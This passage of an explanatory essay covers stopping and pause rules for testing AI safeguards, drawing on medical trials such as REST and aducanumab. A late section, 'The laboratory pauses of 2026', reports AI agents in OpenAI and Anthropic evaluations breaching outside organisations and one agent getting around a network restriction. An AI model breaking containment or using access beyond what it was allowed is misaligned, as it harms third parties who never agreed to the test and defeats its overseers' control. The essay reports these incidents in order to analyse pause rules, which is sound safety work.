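| Type of score | Low performance | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 84% | 59% | 77% |
| Grade from 0 to 10 | 75% | 57% | 92% |
| Continuous | 97% | 93% | 95% |

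The evaluation ran to the end each time while the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Scores from the shortened and full runs differed by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most. An item-by-item comparison showed that the two were equivalent in six settings and was inconclusive in three. With all nine pooled, the average difference was 0.0003. This is good evidence that the full runs contained many redundant trials, but it can't show what the full runs missed. An output that appears once in 10,000 responses would be absent from a set of 2,000 responses 82% of the time, and the full and shortened scores would then agree exactly.

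### Does the protection work for rare events?

None of the nine settings tested the protection for rare successes, which starts at a success rate of 1%. The lowest success rate among them was about 5%, from GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard maths problems. An appendix to *Knowing When to Stop* tests the protection on synthetic pass-or-fail data with intended success rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 15%.

In the 1% condition, the generated data had a success rate of 0.65%. Without the protection, the tool stopped after 120 of 2,000 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the actual rate. With the factor of five, it stopped after 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. With factors of 10 and 50, it used 1,590 to 1,920 runs and was only slightly more accurate.

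However, the protection in this experiment switched on when the estimated rate was below 10%, while in the released tool it switches on only below 1%. The estimate after 120 runs was 2.7%, so with the released setting the protection might not have switched on in time to prevent the early stop. The result therefore supports using the factor of five once the protection is on, but it doesn't support the 1% threshold for switching it on.

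A simpler model shows how far the factor of five can help. Suppose the prior is Beta(1,1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n runs with no successes, the posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), and the width of the 97% interval with equal tails is

0.985^(1/(n+1)) − 0.015^(1/(n+1)).

The width falls below 0.05 after 81 runs. With the factor of five, it must fall below 0.01, which takes 416 runs. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would go unseen in 416 runs about two times in three. A width of 0.01 is ten times that rate, so reaching it is almost no evidence about whether the behaviour exists. An evaluator who cares about a rate of 1 in 1,000 needs a target width of at most 0.001, which takes about 4,180 runs without a success.

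The tool's own model differs from this one, so the numbers of runs would also differ. Its default prior for the grouping puts about 95% of the probability on success rates between 5% and 95%. For numerical stability, the model also keeps each item's estimated rate at or above 0.25%, or 1 in 400, so the average over items can't fall below that, however many clean runs the evaluator collects. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the whole interval lies above it.

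Setting a narrower target width for the interval may not be enough, because the stabilisation criterion can still end the run. In a test with that criterion set 100 times looser than the default, the tool saved 75–81% of runs whether the target width was 0.05 or 0.005. The intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations with moderately varied items, nominal 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time.

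For ordinary benchmarks, these faults are modest, and the tool saves a great deal of computing. AISI recommends that evaluators first test it on their own completed evaluations, then record the stops it proposes during a full run, and only then let it stop evaluations live. But for harms well below 1 in 400, the exact limits and likelihood ratios described earlier are a better choice.

### Why the stopping rule might not matter

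*Knowing When to Stop* justifies its repeated checks by the stopping rule principle, which holds that the reason for stopping should not affect the conclusions drawn from the data. The statistician George Barnard proposed the principle in the late 1940s. Leonard Savage, later one of its best-known defenders, heard it from him in 1952. Savage wrote in a note, quoted in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), that he first thought the idea was "patently wrong" and that no statistician should have proposed it. He later found it hard to believe that anyone could reject it.

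The argument has two premises. One is that the likelihood, the probability of the data at each possible value of the unknown rate, is the same whatever the reason for stopping, apart from a constant. Suppose the safeguard trial has produced a 9–3 split, and the twelfth event was in the safeguard group. One company had planned to stop after 12 events. Another, with identical data, had planned to stop at the third event in the safeguard group. If θ is the probability that an event falls in that group, the likelihoods are

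stop after 12 events: 220 × θ³(1 − θ)⁹

stop at the third safeguard event: 55 × θ³(1 − θ)⁹.

The 220 and the 55 are the numbers of possible orders of events under the two plans. They don't depend on θ, so they carry no information about the safeguard.

The other premise is that conclusions should depend only on the likelihood and the prior. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1, which removes the constants. Under either plan, the data are 3.9 times as probable if the safeguard halves the harm as they are if it does nothing. Given both premises, the two companies should reach the same conclusion.

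Significance testing conflicts with the second premise. A p-value includes the probability of more extreme results that did not occur, and the two plans differ in which results were possible. The one-sided p-value is 0.073 for the first company and 0.033 for the second, so only the second can claim a benefit at the 5% level. Bayesians find this difference absurd because nobody's intentions changed what happened to the users, while frequentists consider it correct because the two plans would produce misleading results at different rates.

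*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) gives a short general proof that the posterior is the same whether or not the analysis accounts for the stopping rule. If the rule depends only on the data, the data determine whether the test stops. The probability of stopping, given the data at which the test stopped, is therefore 1 under every hypothesis, and it cancels in Bayes' theorem.

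This proof also shows when the principle fails. If a manager ends the safeguard trial after hearing from the support team about several harms that reviewers have not yet confirmed, the decision to stop is evidence of harm that the official count leaves out. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) calls such a rule informative. The remedy is to add the missing reports to the analysis.

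The prior must not depend on the plan either. Some "objective" priors do, because their formulas take into account how the data are collected. With Jeffreys' prior, a common choice, the first company would expect 27% of future events to fall in the safeguard group, and the second 24%. The item-level part of optstop has a related problem because it builds its prior from the data, whereas the grouping-level model has a fixed prior. *Knowing When to Stop* acknowledges that the principle does not strictly cover the item-level part, but argues that the prior's influence fades as runs accumulate.

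### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

Critics object that a company could keep looking at the data until the posterior supports the conclusion the company wants. If the company gives θ a flat prior and stops for benefit when the posterior probability that the safeguard reduces harm passes 97.5%, each look is nearly the same as an ordinary one-sided test at the 2.5% level. If the safeguard does nothing, a company that looks five times will falsely find a benefit roughly 7% of the time, and one that keeps looking without limit is certain to reach 97.5% eventually.

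One Bayesian reply is that this prior assigns zero probability to the possibility the critic has in mind, that the safeguard has exactly no effect, so the posterior can only favour benefit or harm. If the company instead gives "no effect" a prior probability of one half, raising the probability of an effect to 97.5% requires data that are 39 times as probable under the alternative as under "no effect". This ratio is called the Bayes factor. If the safeguard has no effect, the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches 39 is at most 1 in 39, or 2.6%, by the same argument that limits the gambler's winnings in an anytime-valid test.

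*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that an experimenter who reports a Bayes factor can't mislead readers by stopping at a convenient moment without saying so. The stopping rule only has to guarantee that the test eventually ends. But readers must also see all the data, because a company that ran five trials and reported only one would mislead a Bayesian as easily as anyone else.

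The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended repeated looks at the data with a simulation, which de Heide and Grünwald (2017) repeated in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. It generated 20,000 datasets in which an effect was zero and 20,000 in which its size was drawn from a bell-shaped prior. Sampling stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Among datasets that ended with given odds, the ratio of those with an effect to those without one was about equal to those odds, so early stopping had not made the odds misleading.

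### When the prior is wrong

Rouder's simulation drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. De Heide and Grünwald object that most researchers use default priors, which are chosen for convenience and which nobody would bet on. When they fixed the unknown quantities at particular values, the odds were often wrong under optional stopping. They accept that someone whose prior adequately expresses her beliefs can stop when she likes, but they think such people are rare.

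The flat prior for the safeguard trial is an example of a prior that nobody believes. It gives a 25% chance that the safeguard more than triples the harm, and another 25% that it cuts the harm by more than two-thirds. Suppose that nine safeguards in ten actually do nothing and the tenth halves the harm. If the company looks once, after 90 events, about 18% of the safeguards that pass the 97.5% limit will be useless. If it looks five times and stops at the first pass, nearly 40% will be. Yet under the flat prior, each safeguard that passes has at most a 2.5% posterior probability of failing to reduce harm.

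The prior was equally wrong in both cases, but the error did much more harm with repeated looks at the data. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin examined this weakness in *Sensitivity of Bayes Inference with Data-Dependent Stopping Rules* (1984). Bayesian conclusions that ignore the stopping rule can depend more heavily on the prior when the data determine the stopping point.

A Bayesian can answer that the problem is a poor prior and that a better one would fix it. That is right in this example, since a prior with 90% on "no effect" would have required far stronger evidence. But this advice is hard to follow when the harm is rare. With 18 events, the prior still has a large influence on the posterior, and there may be no earlier safeguards from which to estimate how often safeguards work. Sceptical and enthusiastic parties may also choose different priors.

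The stopping rule can matter to a Bayesian even with a correct prior. Gandenberger (2017), in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, argues that the frequentist practice of attending to stopping rules often has a Bayesian rationale, although the rules leave the posterior unchanged. The clearest case is the choice of a rule before the trial. A regulator asked to approve the company's plan has no data yet, and must consider how often the plan would lead to approval of a useless safeguard or leave users exposed to a harmful one, both of which depend on the stopping rule.

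The stopping rule principle therefore covers less than its defenders sometimes suggest. It concerns what one person, with a prior she believes, should conclude from complete data, not how often a company's policy of stopping at 97.5% will be wrong. The company can find that out by simulating the policy under several plausible assumptions about the intervention's true effect, and can raise the limit if errors are too common. With the flat prior and five looks, a limit of about 99.2%, which is close to Pocock's boundary, would reduce false findings of benefit from roughly 7% to about 2.5%.

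### Testing again after a failure

Software engineers faced a related problem before language models existed. If a safety-critical program fails during its final test, they must fix the fault and decide how many failure-free runs to require of the repaired program. One proposal was to treat it as a new program and repeat the original test. Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (1997) that this isn't always conservative, even though it gives no credit for successful runs before the failure. They proposed Bayesian rules instead.

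With a flat prior, the number of further runs needed after a failure depends on when the failure occurred. Suppose the engineers want to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. With no failures, they need 2,994 runs. If the program fails once, and they cautiously assume that the fix made no difference, they need about 4,740 runs in total, with no further failures. If the failure came at run 500, about 4,240 runs remain, so repeating the original test would be too lenient. If it came at run 2,500, only about 2,240 remain, so repeating the test would be stricter than necessary.

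Littlewood and Wright also found that the degree of conservatism depends on how the engineers express the requirement. Suppose they want a 95% chance that the next 100 runs will all succeed. With the same prior, this takes 1,899 runs without a failure, or about 3,850 runs with one. Even if the failure comes on the last run of the first test, the program needs about 1,950 more runs. Under this requirement, the test after a failure is always longer than the original, as most people would expect of a cautious rule.

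A developer who patches a chatbot after a harmful output faces the same choice. Restarting the test after each patch limits the chance that any one bad version passes, but the developer can try many times. If the patches achieve nothing and the harm rate stays at 1 in 1,000, each attempt at 2,994 clean runs has a 5% chance of success, and the developer would pass within 14 attempts about half the time. Passing through repeated attempts is much harder if the earlier failures count.

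The calculation assumes that a fix leaves the system no worse than before. This assumption is easier to defend for a program in which engineers can trace and remove a fault than for a language model, where training against one harmful response can change many others. If a patch may have made the model worse, clean runs from before the patch shouldn't count in the model's favour, and the developer needs a full new test as well as a record of the earlier failures.

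## Stopping for benefit, for harm and for futility

A stopping rule can require stronger evidence for some conclusions than for others. In the safeguard trial, the company might stop because the safeguard reduces severe harm, because it increases severe harm, or because the trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. In the last case, statisticians call the trial futile.

| Reason to stop | What the company claims | Evidence it needs | Cost if the claim is wrong |
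|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The safeguard reduces severe harm | A reduction too large to be chance, allowing for repeated looks | Users rely on a useless safeguard, and work on better ones may stop |
| Harm | The safeguard probably increases severe harm | More events with the safeguard than chance would easily explain | The company discards a harmless or useful safeguard |
| Futility | The trial is unlikely to show a benefit | A low chance of success at the planned end | The company gives up on a safeguard that works |

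Futility is a judgement about the trial, so a trial that enrols too few users can be futile even if the safeguard works. Wrongly stopping for futility reduces the trial's power but can't produce a false finding of benefit.

### Why harm might need less proof

The argument for stopping sooner for harm than for benefit runs as follows.

1. While the trial continues, its users bear the risk, and they can't see the interim results that might persuade them to leave.
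2. Stopping for harm returns users to the old chatbot, whose harm rate the company knows. Stopping for benefit gives everyone a system with a short record.
3. The company would reject the safeguard whether it doubled the harm or raised it by a tenth, so it doesn't need a precise estimate. To adopt the safeguard, it must know that the benefit justifies the costs and side effects.
4. Once the evidence of harm is moderately strong, more data would therefore rarely change the decision, but collecting them could injure more people.

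If these premises hold, the boundary for harm should be easier to cross than the boundary for benefit. However, the first premise applies to both groups. If the safeguard works, a strict boundary for benefit leaves the users without it exposed for longer. The case for treating harm differently therefore depends mostly on the second and third premises.

The main objection to a lenient boundary for harm is that a false alarm can lead the company to abandon a useful safeguard. This mistake is harder to correct than a false finding of benefit. The company can keep collecting data on a useless safeguard it has adopted and may discover its mistake, but if it withdraws a useful one after a run of bad luck, nobody uses the safeguard again, so there are no new data to show that it works. The objection is more serious the more often a lenient boundary raises false alarms.

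### A vaccine trial built around a rare harm

The Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial (REST) had a lenient boundary for a very rare harm. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In 1999 an earlier vaccine, RotaShield, left the US market because about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Merck then had to show that its vaccine, RotaTeq, did not carry a similar risk. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial's design. Most of its authors worked for Merck.

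The researchers planned to enrol 60,000 infants and give half of them a placebo. If the result was still unclear, they would add groups of 10,000, up to 100,000 infants in total. Even with 60,000 infants, they expected only eight cases within 42 days of a dose if the vaccine was harmless.

A monitoring board learned which group each confirmed case belonged to as soon as it was reported, and advised after every case whether to continue. It could recommend stopping whenever the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio rose above 1. The researchers made no correction for repeated looks at the data, so that the trial would stop more readily for harm. Six cases with the vaccine and none with placebo would have been enough to recommend stopping, by an exact binomial calculation.

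A second harm boundary covered the week after each dose, when RotaShield had been most dangerous. It compared vaccine cases in that week with placebo cases over the full 42 days, which gave the board more placebo cases to compare against. Over three doses, this meant 21 days of risk in the vaccine group and 102 in the placebo group, because the planners counted only 30 days after each of the first two doses. If the vaccine were harmless, the vaccine group would be expected to have 21/(21 + 102), or 17%, of the cases counted. (The paper prints this fraction as 21/102, which is 21%, but uses the correct 17%.) Three vaccine cases would have reached this boundary if the placebo group had one case or none.

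To pass, the vaccine had to avoid crossing the harm boundaries, and the upper limit of the confidence interval for the rate ratio had to be 10 or less at the end of the trial. With eight cases, that meant no more than four in the vaccine group. Heyse and colleagues chose such a high limit because they expected so few cases.

In simulations, the trial stopped by mistake 6% of the time when the vaccine was harmless. It almost always stopped when the vaccine multiplied the risk by six or more. When the vaccine had RotaShield's pattern of risk, the trial stopped 85% or 91% of the time, depending on which study of RotaShield the pattern came from.

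*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports a trial that enrolled another 10,000 infants because the results from the first 60,000 were inconclusive. Within 42 days of a dose, there were six cases of intussusception among 34,035 infants given the vaccine and five among 34,003 given placebo. The rate ratio was 1.2 before adjustment for the sequential design and 1.6 after it, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 6.4. The vaccine reduced hospital admissions and emergency visits for the targeted rotavirus types by 94.5%.

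Later studies in Australia and the United States, cited in *The Apparent Lack of the Risk of Intussusception Immediately After Rotavirus Vaccination*, found that RotaTeq did carry a small risk of intussusception in the week after the first dose. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* puts the risk at roughly four to six times the normal rate for RotaTeq and a similar vaccine, Rotarix, and states that the trials could not have detected the increase. At the background rate assumed in REST, about 1 infant in 100,000 has an intussusception in any given week. A fivefold risk for one week would add four cases per 100,000, or one or two among the 34,000 vaccinated infants.

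Combining trials hardly helps when the harm is rare, because the total number of cases can still be small. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* pooled the trials that reported cases of intussusception within 31 days and found only 20, 11 with a vaccine and 9 with placebo.

The later findings also strengthen the objection about false alarms, because even a real harm may be a poor reason to abandon a vaccine. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* cites a model of rotavirus vaccination in 14 Latin American countries, which estimated that vaccinating the children born in one year would prevent 4,124 deaths and might cause 10 through intussusception. A board that looked only at intussusception could have ended a programme that, by this estimate, would prevent about 400 deaths for each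 one it might cause.

### The same rule in the safeguard trial

The safeguard trial differs from REST because the same outcome measures both benefit and harm. A safeguard that halves severe harm is unlikely to appear to double it, so a lenient boundary for harm is less likely to stop the trial of an effective safeguard.

Suppose the company copies REST and stops for harm whenever a one-sided test is significant at the 2.5% level, without correcting for its five looks. The splits that would stop the trial at successive looks are 4–14, 11–25, 19–35, 27–45 and 35–55, with the group without the safeguard first. If the safeguard does nothing, the chance of stopping for harm at one of these looks is about 5% by exact calculation. If it halves the harm, the chance is about 1 in 7,000 at the first look, and later looks add little.

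If the safeguard doubles the harm, this rule has a 23% chance of stopping the trial after 18 events, compared with 10% for Pocock's boundary and none for O'Brien–Fleming. Most false alarms would remove safeguards that do nothing, which is a small loss. The objection is much stronger when the safeguard has an important benefit that the trial does not count in the same outcome, as the rotavirus vaccine did.

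### Conditional power

Futility depends on what is likely to happen in the rest of the trial. Conditional power is the probability that the final result will be significant, given the data so far and an assumed effect for the data still to come. For a trial that tests for benefit at the end, it is approximately

Φ([z√t + θ(1 − t) − c] ÷ √(1 − t)).

Here z is the current test statistic, t is the information fraction, c is the final boundary, and θ is the average value the statistic would have at the end of a full trial with the assumed effect. The data so far contribute z√t to the final statistic. The remaining data should add θ(1 − t) on average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − t).

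Suppose the safeguard trial has an 18–18 split after 36 of its 90 events. Then z is 0, t is 0.4 and c is 1.96. If the safeguard really halves the harm, θ is 3.16 and conditional power is 47% (45% by an exact binomial calculation). If the current trend continues, future events will also divide equally, so θ is 0 and conditional power is 0.6%.

The company could use one of these numbers to justify continuing and the other to justify stopping. Assuming that the safeguard halves the harm is optimistic, since an 18–18 split is about eight times as probable if the safeguard has no effect. But the current trend is also unreliable, because it is based on only 36 events. Gallo and Roychoudhury (2023), in *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab*, warn against treating either kind of conditional power as the trial's real chance of success. Some Bayesian designs instead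 use the predictive probability, which averages conditional power over the possible effects. With a flat prior, it is about 5% here.

Another way to judge a futility rule is by the mistakes it would cause. The table shows two possible rules for the look at 36 events, in a trial that otherwise runs to 90 events. The second rule is equivalent to stopping when conditional power under the current trend is below 20%.

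| Stop for futility if the split is | Chance of stopping if the safeguard does nothing | Chance of stopping if it halves the harm | Power lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–18 or worse | 57% | 3% | about 1 percentage point |
| 20–16 or worse | 80% | 11% | about 6 percentage points |

The stricter condition, which stops a trial only if the safeguard group has had at least as many injuries as the control group, is a good trade-off. It would end more than half of the trials of useless safeguards early, and each early stop would reduce the number of users needed by about 540,000. It reduces power only slightly, because fewer than half of the trials of working safeguards that it stopped would have gone on to show a benefit. The 20% rule also stops some trials in which the safeguard group has had fewer injuries. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculate a similar error rate, 9.2%, for a 20% threshold halfway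 through a trial, and would seldom recommend that threshold.

They prefer non-binding futility boundaries, which let the company continue after crossing one if other evidence justifies it. The boundary for benefit stays as strict as if no futility rule existed, so continuing does not raise the false-positive rate.

### The aducanumab trials

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, for futility. Both tested aducanumab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. They had the same design and enrolled 3,285 patients in total. They measured how far patients declined over 78 weeks on a scale of memory and daily functioning.

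Biogen planned to calculate conditional power once about half of the patients in each trial had finished follow-up. It could declare a trial futile if conditional power was below 20%. The calculation assumed that future patients in both trials would show the average effect seen so far across the two trials. Pooling the trials makes the estimate more precise if the drug works equally well in both.

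At the interim analysis, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE but 15% more in ENGAGE. Conditional power, calculated from the pooled effect, was 12% for EMERGE and 0% for ENGAGE. The monitoring board recommended stopping, and Biogen agreed.

Biogen then analysed the additional data collected before the announcement. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the high dose reduced decline by 22% in EMERGE, a statistically significant result (p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 2% more than those on placebo (p = 0.833). At the request of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), conditional power was recalculated using each trial's own trend. It was still 0% for ENGAGE, but 59% for EMERGE.

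Budd Haeberlein and colleagues, many of them Biogen employees, attribute the mistaken forecast to the assumptions that the drug had similar effects in both trials and that its effect stayed constant over time. But Biogen had changed the protocol during the trials so that more patients could receive the full dose. The changes affected more patients in EMERGE because it had started later.

Gallo and Roychoudhury show how much the pooling mattered. If a drug has its hoped-for effect in two identical trials, a 20% threshold with a pooled estimate has a 4.6% chance of wrongly marking each trial as futile. If the drug works in one trial and does nothing in the other, that chance rises to 17% for the trial in which it works. They add that such different results should have made the decision makers question whether the planned threshold still applied, but they decline to judge the decision itself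 because they do not know everything the board knew.

The FDA told Biogen that it would have been better not to declare futility. Paul Aisen, one of the researchers on the trials, told Chemistry World that the interim analysis had done everyone "a huge disservice" (*US FDA advisors vote against approving Biogen's aducanumab*). He argued that such analyses lack the power to judge small effects. Gallo and Roychoudhury oppose abandoning futility analyses, because continuing a hopeless trial can expose patients to needless risk.

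It doesn't follow that aducanumab worked. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* raises the possibility that a chance worsening in EMERGE's placebo group created the apparent benefit. NHS SPS's *Failure to demonstrate efficacy of aducanumab* summarises other researchers' argument that a third trial is needed because two trials with conflicting results can't prove that the drug works. According to Pink Sheet's *Biogen’s Aducanumab*, the FDA's briefing document described EMERGE as persuasive, but the agency's statistical reviewers disagreed and also wanted a new trial. *Conventional Versus New Treatment* reports that ten of 11 outside advisers voted against the drug and one abstained. The FDA approved it in June 2021, while European and Japanese regulators declined to.

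The decision to stop was questionable even if the drug does not work. EMERGE had a 59% chance of reaching a significant result if its own trend continued (its conditional power), and only 55% of patients across the two trials completed them. Continuing might have shown whether the trials differed because of dose or chance. The board could also have waited for a later interim analysis, as Gallo and Roychoudhury recommend when results are ambiguous.

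A company testing a chatbot safeguard could make the same mistake if it updates the safeguard halfway through the trial. It should calculate conditional power for the new version separately, although it may have too few events for a reliable estimate.

### When one event should pause a test

A pause rule can require much less evidence than a stopping rule because it only has to justify a review. RotaShield's history included both steps. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* recounts that the US temporarily suspended vaccination after 15 reports of intussusception, and that a national study then confirmed the increased risk. The reports were enough to justify investigating, although they could not establish how much of the illness the vaccine had caused.

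A useful pause rule specifies what triggers the pause, what must stop, who reviews the evidence and what must happen before the test resumes. If the rule sets no condition for resuming, a pause can become permanent without justification, or end as soon as the delay becomes inconvenient.

A single event is a good reason to pause the trial if it should almost never happen, or if reviewers can see what caused it. If a transcript shows that the safeguard itself gave a user dangerous instructions, the company should pause at once. Pausing after every severe injury would be impractical, since about 30 users with the safeguard would be injured by the end of the trial even if it works as hoped. The company could instead pause if the first five injuries all occur among users with the safeguard. The chance of this is 3% if the safeguard does nothing, 0.4% if it halves the harm and 13% if it doubles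 it.

### AMIE in the clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google and a Boston hospital tested AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a doctor. The study used both single-event stops and a planned pause. The single-event stops ended a conversation but not the study. A physician watched every conversation live and had to interrupt if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused the patient significant distress, if the conversation might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

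The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients until they had reviewed all the transcripts and other data. They had planned this pause whether or not anything went wrong. They found no reason to change the protocol and continued until 100 patients had completed a conversation.

No physician had to stop a conversation for any of the four reasons. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, Google, 2026) calls this evidence of AMIE's "conversational safety", but it is evidence only about common problems. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 conversations gives an upper 95% limit of about 3% on the stop rate, or 3,000 in 100,000, which is 300 times the running example's rate of severe harm without the safeguard.

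Even that limit combines two systems, because the researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one after 50 conversations to reduce delays. If the two versions had different risks, the limit for each is nearly 6%. Conversations that were not stopped could still contain errors. Physicians made safety-related or corrective remarks in three cases, once to rule out a possible emergency. The study also excluded patients seeking help with mental health, where many of the most serious harms in the safeguard trial would probably occur.

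### A pause rule for an AI coach

A Korean trial of an AI coach has a much more detailed rule. In *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, Back, Choi and Youn (2026) plan to give 86 elite athletes either four weeks of spoken coaching for anxiety or a relaxation recording. Software checks the coaching transcripts for signs of danger and grades them on three levels. Level 3 calls for immediately notifying an emergency contact and, if necessary, the emergency services.

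The researchers must suspend enrolment and all sessions if any of the following happens:

- two level 3 alerts across the trial
- a suicide attempt or suicide by any participant
- a psychiatric admission that may be related to the trial
- any other serious adverse event that may be related to the trial
- a confirmed level 3 danger sign that the software missed

Apart from the alerts, a single suicide attempt triggers the rule, even if the athlete was in the relaxation group, so nobody has to establish the cause first. The lead investigator must suspend the trial the same day, notify the university's ethics board within 24 hours and submit a report within five working days. Participants continue to complete assessments during the suspension, which preserves follow-up data. The trial can resume only if the ethics board approves, and it ends if the board refuses.

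The trigger for a missed danger sign is the most unusual because it responds to a failure of the safeguard before anyone is hurt, but it works only if someone finds the failure. A clinician will check a random 10% of sessions, and every session in the week before a serious alert, an adverse event or a withdrawal for psychological reasons. If the safeguard misses one sign in an athlete and none of these events follows, the audit has only about a 10% chance of catching the miss.

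The trial has no independent monitoring board because, according to Back and colleagues, it is small, takes place at one centre, lasts four weeks for each participant, uses a non-invasive treatment and has no interim analysis of benefit. They also argue that the ethics board and the study psychiatrist already do a monitoring board's work. This is reasonable for benefit, since the trial has no rule for stopping early for benefit. It is less convincing for harm, because the psychiatrist who judges whether an event is related also belongs to the study. Requiring outside approval to resume only partly solves this problem, since an event judged unrelated may never trigger the stopping rule for harm.

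### The laboratory pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after AI agents reached systems outside their tests. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

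A wider pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India, citing an OpenAI report, traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

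Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Neither company appears to have published a rule naming these triggers in advance. Semafor reported that in February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. That pledge concerned the risks of more capable models, so it might not have covered a badly configured test.

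The injured parties in these incidents had not agreed to take part in any test. One confirmed breach proves that the containment failed, so it would make no sense to keep counting breaches until their rate became statistically significant. After a single breach, a written rule could suspend every evaluation that uses the same containment and require someone outside the team to confirm the repair before testing resumes. Under OpenAI's stated condition, OpenAI makes that judgement itself, whereas the Korean researchers can't restart their trial of 86 athletes on their own authority.

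## How few events mislead

A stopping rule can hold the false-positive rate at 5% and still leave the company with a badly wrong idea of how well its safeguard works. Suppose the safeguard trial has a 15–3 split at its first look and stops for benefit under Pocock's boundary. The observed rate ratio is 3/15, or 0.2, which suggests that the safeguard prevents 80% of severe harms. If it really prevents half of them, each event has a one in three chance of falling in the safeguard group. The probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 such events among 18 are then

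0.07% + 0.61% + 2.59% + 6.90% = 10.2%.

If a safeguard halves the harm, about one trial in ten will stop at this look. Only an estimated reduction of at least 80% crosses the boundary, so every trial that stops here will have an estimate at least that large, and the average will be 83%.

Trials that don't stop early slightly underestimate the safeguard's effect, because the trials with the luckiest early results have already stopped. In a simpler design with one early look at 18 events and a final analysis at 90, the trials that continue show an average reduction of 49%, just below the true value. Across all the trials, stopped and completed, exactly a third of the events occur in the safeguard group, which is the correct share. The exaggeration appears only when someone looks at the stopped trials alone, as a reader of a single published trial does.

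For a 15–3 split, the usual 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.06 to 0.69, which includes the true ratio of 0.5. A press release would probably report the estimated 80% reduction rather than the interval.

### Evidence from medicine

*Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 143 medical trials that were stopped early because the treatment seemed to work. Of the trials that counted events, half stopped with 66 or fewer events. The median risk ratio was 0.53, so the typical trial reported that treatment cut the risk of the bad outcome by almost half. Trials with fewer events reported larger effects, and no trial with more than 195 events had a risk ratio below 0.50.

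Small trials that stop early might report large effects because they can stop only when the observed effect is large. To test whether such effects are exaggerated, *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that had not. The risk ratio in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times the risk ratio in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials of a treatment found a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically have found 43%. The gap depended heavily on the number of events.

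| Events in the stopped trial | Risk ratio in stopped trials ÷ risk ratio in the others |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 |

The safeguard trial ends at 90 events, so it belongs in the top row whenever it stops. About three-quarters of the stopped medical trials had a formal stopping rule, but having one made no significant difference to the exaggeration once Bassler and colleagues allowed for the number of events. They also expect trials stopped for harm to exaggerate the harm in the same way. If the safeguard trial stops for harm at 4–14, the safeguard will appear to multiply severe harm by 3.5, even if the true effect is to double it.

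### Is the comparison fair?

Several statisticians objected in letters to *JAMA*, which had published the study. In *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor (2010) compared the analysis to moving patients who did well into the treatment group after a trial and then announcing that the treatment works. Trials enter the "stopped" group because they showed large effects, so that group inevitably shows larger effects than the other trials. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes argued that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a subset of its results. They wrote that the estimates have negligible bias when averaged over all the trials a stopping rule produces, and that leaving the stopped trials out of a review would itself create bias.

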